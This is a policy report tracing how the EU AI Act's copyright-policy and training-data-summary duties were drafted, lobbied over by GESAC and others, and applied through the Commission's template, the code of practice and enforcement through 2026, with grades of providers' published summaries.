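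The ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February. Foo's *France now backing EU AI rules, EU source says* reported that French support came with "strict conditions", including a balance between transparency and business secrecy. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, France had already made sure that a recital mentioned business secrecy. A note of 26 January from the Belgian presidency of the Council of the European Union shows that the recital on the summary mentioned trade secrets by then.

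The European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. GESAC and its allies welcomed the vote the same day in a statement that appears in Cineuropa's *Las organizaciones culturales y creativas europeas dan la bienvenida*. They called the duties the "first tools for rightsholders to enforce their rights" and asked for a formal role in drafting the template. They also described the summary as one "of the works used for training", which again overstated the requirement, since a provider can summarise its training content without naming any works.

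France also raised the template in a formal statement at the Act's adoption, asking that it balance business confidentiality with the exercise of copyright holders' rights. The statement is printed in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The Act is dated 13 June 2024. The Official Journal published it on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*.

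### Article 53 and its recitals

The two duties are in points (c) and (d) of Article 53(1) (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 53*). Point (c) requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU "law on copyright and related rights", and in particular for finding and honouring opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the 2019 directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The final version omits the words "where applicable", which followed that phrase in the November text. Point (d) is the summary duty, which had changed more since the first draft.

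| Date | Text | What the provider must summarise | Detail and form |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Parliament's leaked draft | Use of protected training data | "A summary" |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | "Use of training data protected under copyright law" | "Sufficiently detailed" |
| 17 October 2023 | Presidency note | "The content used for training" | Sufficiently detailed; AI Office template |
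| 28 November 2023 | Presidency's legal text | Content used to train the model | Unchanged |
| 13 June 2024 | Article 53(1)(d) | Content used to train the model | Unchanged; recital 107 adds guidance |

The presidency made the largest change in its October note. The words "sufficiently detailed" stayed in the text from May 2023 to the final Act. No article defines them, so a reader has to look for their meaning in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. Recitals explain what the articles are for and help courts interpret them, but they do not create duties of their own.

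Recitals 105 and 106 concern the copyright policy. Keller quotes both from a draft that circulated during the final trilogue. Recital 105 restates the existing rules on authorisation and opt-outs. Keller thought the Act's reference to Article 4 should end the dispute about whether the exception covers AI training. He was too optimistic, since Parliament still found the law ambiguous in 2026. But the reference made it harder for groups such as the European Writers' Council to argue that the exception has nothing to do with generative AI.

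Recital 106 says that anyone placing a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with the duty to have a copyright policy, "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying for training took place. The stated reason is that a company should not gain a competitive advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere. Keller noted that this could be read as an attempt to widen the reach of EU copyright through a recital in a different law, and doubted that it would be legally feasible or effective.

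Under Recital 107, in the version that the data-protection firm DATUREX (2024) reproduces, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A provider can list the main datasets it used, such as large public or private databases, and describe its other sources in a narrative. A music AI developer could apparently follow this guidance by naming a few large collections and adding a paragraph about websites, and a songwriter might still not know whether the developer had used her songs.

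The recital changed between December and the final text. The draft that Keller quotes went straight from the words "technically detailed" to the examples. The final version inserts the summary's purpose, to help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" exercise and enforce their rights, and adds that providers should take due account of trade secrets. Rightholders can therefore cite the sentence to argue for a longer summary, and France can cite it to argue for a shorter one.

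According to DATUREX's *Recital 108* (2024), the AI Office should monitor whether a provider has a policy and has published a summary, but it should not check the training data "work-by-work" for copyright compliance. A composer who believes that a company has copied her songs has to pursue the claim under ordinary copyright law.

Developers of open-source models got no exemption from either duty. In November the presidency had asked governments whether they would accept a full exemption from the Act's requirements for open-source models without systemic risk. Article 53(2) contains a narrower exemption, which releases providers who publish a model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a free licence from points (a) and (b), on technical documentation, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Points (c) and (d) still apply. GESAC had praised the December deal for covering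 "all models", which was accurate with regard to open source. Creative Commons and COMMUNIA had wanted lighter duties for open-source developers.

### The July demands and the final law

The Act included the general principle that GESAC's coalition had asked for in the joint letter of July 2023, but few of the specific measures.

| Demand | Result | What the Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with existing copyright law | Met | A copyright policy under Article 53(1)(c) |
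| Detailed records of works and of the basis for access | Refused | General technical documentation for the authorities |
| Information for rightholders | Met only in a recital, in a weaker form | A public summary, which recital 107 says should help them enforce their rights |
| Records from the start of development | Refused | No such duty |
| Coverage of models trained abroad | Met only in a recital | Recital 106, for the copyright policy |
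| Presumption of use if records are missing | Refused | No such rule |

The technical documentation comes closest to the records that the coalition wanted. The November text required it to describe where the training data came from and how the provider had obtained and selected it. An authors' society could use this to answer some of its questions about lawful access, but it has no right to see the documentation. Under Article 53, providers give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request, and confidentiality rules protect its contents. Most open-source developers do not have to draw it up.

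The letter had also called for records from deployers, the companies that use AI systems built by others. Article 53 applies only to providers of models, so a company that only uses another firm's music generator has no duties under it. GESAC's narrower request in October, that services identify protected works when a rightholder asks, also failed.

### How much GESAC influenced the text

Parliament adopted its disclosure clause five weeks before the joint letter appeared, so the letter cannot have produced it. GESAC's October statement cannot have prompted the presidency's note either, since the statement came three days later and welcomed the note.

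The July letter could have influenced the October note, but it had not requested the note's main changes. The letter concerned records of protected works, whereas the presidency extended the summary to all content. The presidency also built its proposal on the opt-out and a template, neither of which the letter mentioned. Removing the distinction between protected and unprotected data addressed a criticism Quintais had made in May. GESAC's October statement had no visible effect on the wording of the November articles. The presidency did not add disclosure on request, and it dropped the duty to demonstrate adequate measures, which GESAC had singled out for praise.

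Recital 106 is the best evidence of GESAC's influence. The joint letter published by GESAC had asked for rules that apply "regardless of the jurisdiction" of training, a phrase that later appeared in the recital. GESAC's October statement combined the same demand with an appeal to "level the playing field", which is close to the reason the recital gives. The presidency's compromise of 28 November included no recital on copyright, so negotiators seem to have added this one in the last days before the deal, well after both GESAC texts. But lawyers routinely use such phrases, and GESAC was one of twelve signatories of the letter. A government wanting to protect its own AI companies from foreign competitors would also have had reason to support the recital without prompting from authors.

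The meeting records cited here do not document any private contacts between GESAC and negotiators, though some may have taken place. CEPIC's *Meeting with Key Negotiators and Experts of the European Parliament* (2023) describes a session on 8 November at which members of Parliament, including Tudorache and Voss, discussed disclosure with the creative sector. The organisers wanted to show that record-keeping was technically feasible. The speakers came from the media group Schibsted, Sony Music and the Danish Rights Alliance, and the account does not mention GESAC. A week later, GESAC's German member GEMA held a public discussion in Brussels with Bavaria's representation to the EU and called for clear transparency rules in the Act. GESAC's entry in the EU register lists no Commission meeting from these months.

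The events in Parliament were also aimed at people who mostly agreed already. The danger came from national governments, and Parliament and the Spanish presidency had reasons unrelated to copyright to resist it, because they wanted binding rules on foundation models in general. Lobbying by authors probably mattered more in January, when France objected to the copyright rule itself and the French culture ministry took the rightholders' side. The newsletter that reports this does not say who had pressed the ministry. The joint statement that GESAC signed on 1 February came late in that dispute, because Germany had declared its support two days earlier and the trade-secrets wording had been in the text since at least 26 January.

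## How the duties were put into practice (August 2024 to December 2026)

When the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, it was still unclear how detailed a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training data had to be. The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose AI models, had to settle this in its template for these summaries. It consulted on the template from 30 July to 18 September 2024 and received more than 430 responses, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

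On 29 October 2024, GESAC and 23 other organisations wrote to European policymakers about how to apply the Act. In the letter, which Walfisz quotes in *Creators demand EU 'meaningfully implement' AI Act*, they accused AI companies of taking content without permission "on an industrial scale". They also said that providers must "demonstrate" that they have a copyright policy, whereas Article 53 requires only that the policy exist.

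### Rival designs for the summary

France produced a detailed design favourable to rightholders, although its government had insisted on protecting business secrets before approving the Act. The culture minister asked a task force of the Higher Council for Literary and Artistic Property, which advises the ministry on copyright, for a template that France could defend in Brussels. Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal (2024) presented the result on 9 December in *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation*.

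Some AI companies had argued that a summary need only name the main data sources. The task force replied that developers could publish the list of ingredients and keep the recipe secret. On this reading, a summary leaves out techniques such as filtering but covers all the content. The amount of detail would depend on the legal status of the material:

- For public-domain and freely licensed works, a general description would be enough.
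- For other data, developers would have to explain how they collected it and on what legal basis, and give unique identifiers where these exist.
- For material from the web, they would also have to list the addresses and the dates of collection.

The summary would include a contact point for rightholders and mention any commercial agreements. It would also cover how the developer handles opt-outs, because the task force considered the copyright policy and the summary parts of the same duty.

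A songwriter could use the addresses and dates to look for pages that carry her lyrics and check whether an opt-out was in force when the developer copied them. But the task force acknowledged that a listed page might never have reached the model, since the developer could have filtered it out. The developer would then have a chance to show that it had complied with the law. In practice, this would have moved some of the burden of proof to the developer, as GESAC's coalition had wanted in 2023.

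The design was hard to reconcile with recital 107, which permits a much less detailed summary. In January 2025 the AI Office (2025) presented its own approach, which followed the recital closely. The template was to be simple and effective and to allow a narrative form.

Open Future, a think tank that promotes the digital commons, wanted its blueprint for the summary to serve people with interests in privacy, research, fair competition and protection from discrimination, as well as copyright. It asked for precise figures on the size and composition of datasets. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future recognised its own classification of data sources in the final template but complained that the Commission had replaced the precise figures with broad ranges.

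### The Commission's template

The European Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duties began to apply. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes it as a "common minimal baseline". The six-page form has three parts, covering general information, data sources and data processing.

| Subject | What the provider discloses |
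|---|---|
| General information | Its name and contact details, the model, the types of data and their approximate size |
| Public datasets | The main datasets |
| Licensed and other private datasets | Whether it used licensed data, and of what type; a description of other private data |
| Scraped websites | The names of its crawlers and the top 10% of the domains they collected from |
| User data | Whether it trained on data from its users |
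| Synthetic data | Whether it trained on AI-generated data, and which models produced it |
| Data processing | How it respects opt-outs and removes illegal content |

The 10% rule ranks domains by the amount of content taken from them. Smaller companies may list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported confusion about the rule's scope. The top 10% of domains probably account for most of the scraped text and could include a big lyrics site, but a songwriter's own website would almost certainly fall below the threshold. Even if the lyrics site is listed, she still does not know whether the developer took the pages with her songs.

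Requiring little disclosure about licensed data makes sense for enforcement, because a publisher that has sold a licence already knows about it. It also gives developers a reason to license, because they then have less to disclose. But an authors' society preparing to negotiate can't learn from the disclosures what other rightholders have sold or for how much.

The recital required the Commission to balance rightholders' interests against trade secrets. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, presented the template as an "easy-to-use document" that would help companies comply and build trust in AI, according to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*.

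Developers' disclosures in California suggest that they would have preferred to reveal even less. State law requires a "high-level summary" of training data, and OpenAI and Anthropic responded with general descriptions. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that companies regard details of particular datasets as competitively sensitive. This concern is reasonable for a dataset a company selected and cleaned at its own expense, but weaker for the name of a crawler, which the operator of every website it visits can normally see.

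### The code of practice

The template governs the summary, while a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet the separate duty to have a copyright policy. On 28 March 2025 major copyright holders rejected the third draft of the code. They said it "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" to authors and performers (Fortune, 2025). Days earlier, some of the lawmakers who negotiated the Act had complained that the same draft weakened the safety tests for powerful models.

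The final code came out on 10 July. Companies that sign its copyright chapter undertake to do five things:

- adopt a copyright policy, keep it up to date and make someone responsible for it;
- collect only lawfully accessible material from the web, without getting around paywalls, and avoid sites that authorities have identified as persistent, commercial-scale infringers;
- obey robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable opt-outs;
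- take proportionate steps to stop their models from producing infringing output;
- give rightholders a contact point and a way to complain.

The complaint procedure gives authors a person at the company to write to, which the Act does not provide. But the code only encourages companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy, so authors may still not know which opt-out signals a company has promised to obey.

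OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*).

### The statement of 30 July 2025

Six days after the template appeared, GESAC and 39 other organisations rejected both documents and the Commission's guidelines on the scope of the rules. Their statement, *A betrayal of the EU AI Act’s objectives* (European Writers' Council, 2025), called the outcome "a missed opportunity". Unlike in November 2023, GESAC signed alongside the writers, composers, journalists and actors, as well as record companies, publishers and film producers.

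The signatories said the Commission had "largely ignored" their feedback, to the sole benefit of AI companies. This was partly unfair, because the template includes crawler names, a list of domains and a field on opt-outs, all of which help rightholders more than developers. But the signatories were right that it would not reveal most of the protected works in a training set, because providers do not have to name works. They asked the Commission to revisit the package and enforce Article 53 meaningfully, and called on Parliament and the member states to challenge the process.

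### Deadlines, fines and the first requests

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Providers of models already on the market on that date have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary.

The EU has since amended the Act's timetable with a law known as the AI Omnibus. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that the law postpones the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI in regulated products to August 2028. It did not delay enforcement against providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that this enforcement began on 2 August 2026 and covers both the copyright policy and the summary. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission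 can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies were asked about copyright. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to answer.

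The AI Office has also opened a complaints channel where any person or organisation can report a suspected breach. An authors' society could use it to report a missing summary, but not to settle a claim over a particular song.

### What providers have published

Most large developers waited until enforcement was close. By 20 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues, from Mozilla and the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, had found four summaries, all from open-source projects or smaller companies. They also found a similar document for a Microsoft model, but nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

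The later deadline for older models explains only part of this. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 in November, both after the duty took effect. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that the documentation for these models described the training data only very briefly, much as it had for earlier versions. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were still working out the requirements.

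AI Accountability Lab had found 39 training-data summaries by 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began. By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, as well as another 46 models that the lab thought needed a summary. New models account for some of the increase, but the timing suggests that the prospect of fines had more effect than the duty alone.

The researchers grade each summary by answering up to 242 questions about it. An answer scores zero, a half or one, and questions about data sources carry more weight. The transparency grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade measures how easily readers can find and understand the information. These are some of the results:

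| Provider | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

The researchers count optional fields as if they were mandatory, so a low grade does not prove that a company broke the law. A high grade does not mean that authors can trace their works, either. Bria, which makes image generators, trained its model only on licensed data and had little to disclose, but its summary received an A for usefulness in the original study. Still, the wide gap between the open projects and the largest companies weakens the argument that the form is too difficult to complete. Small developers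 with far fewer lawyers completed it, although they often had simpler datasets to describe.

### A songwriter reads a summary

A songwriter who has put an opt-out in her website's robots.txt file and wants to know whether Mistral respected it first has to find the right summary. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that Mistral, like Google and Anthropic, kept its summaries on a separate page that the researchers found almost by accident.

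Once there, she can compare Mistral's models within the same family and see when each came on the market, because Mistral publishes a separate summary for each. Google publishes a single document for a whole family, which makes this harder. She can also read what each company says about the broad types of data it used.

But as of August 2026 Mistral had not named its crawlers, so the songwriter could not search her website's visitor records for them or block them by name in robots.txt. The template requires providers to list the domains they scraped, but the researchers found none that had. She therefore could not check whether Mistral had collected from her site or from the lyrics sites that carry her songs.

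Many developers also say they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages published in dated versions, but most don't say which version. If they did, an author could search that version for her own pages.

If Mistral filled in every field, she would know much more about where it collected data and how it handles opt-outs. She would still not know whether a particular song was in the training data, since the form does not cover individual works. A company's statement that it honours opt-outs would not prove that it had honoured hers. Maynard notes that xAI says in its summary for Grok 4.5 that it respects opt-out signals directly, without having signed the code, but a reader cannot test this.

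She could find out more about Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland. Maynard reports that its developers used public datasets and say they did not operate their own crawler. She could search those datasets for her lyrics, much as artists searched for their pictures in LAION-5B in 2023. This is possible because the developers chose to use open data, which Article 53 does not require.

### The return of the presumption of use

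Because the summaries cannot establish whether a developer used a given work, GESAC has returned to the idea of a presumption of use, and now lists a "presumption mechanism" among its demands for new EU legislation. In the joint letter of July 2023, the presumption was a penalty for failing to keep records. GESAC now says the presumption would enable a functioning licensing market, which suggests that GESAC sees it mainly as a way to get developers to negotiate licences.

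The European Parliament took up the idea in its resolution of 10 March 2026, which asked the Commission to propose a rebuttable presumption. The resolution was based on Axel Voss's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. Its fit with GESAC's programme is weak evidence that GESAC brought it about. Voss had already tried in April 2023 to make AI companies ask for permission, before GESAC published anything on the AI Act, and organisations of writers, journalists and translators also issued a joint statement on his report.

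The Commission welcomed the resolution in its formal reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), but has so far opened consultations rather than proposed a law. In May 2026 it asked whether rightholders have adequate access to information about training data. MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reported that a targeted proposal could follow in early 2027. A second consultation ran from 29 September to 3 November and also covered live-event piracy, performers' pay and scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

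In November, the Journal du Net opinion piece *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) criticised the bill that the French Senate had adopted in April. It argued that the bill would require developers to prove that they had not used a work, which is impossible, and that it would multiply lawsuits and harm French AI companies. The objection about proof is strongest for a song whose lyrics appear on thousands of websites under different titles, and weaker for a book or a film, because a developer with good records could search its data for the work.

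A case before the EU's Court of Justice shows why rightholders want the presumption. The Hungarian company Like Company sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles, and the Hungarian court sent the Court of Justice several questions, including some about how the models behind Gemini were trained. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the Court on 3 November to treat the training questions as hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles.

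Szpunar nevertheless discussed training, and concluded that it involves copying protected works and that the three-step test does not require a narrower reading of the text-and-data-mining exception. His opinion does not bind the Court, but if the judges follow it, authors who want to keep their works out of training will depend even more on opt-outs.
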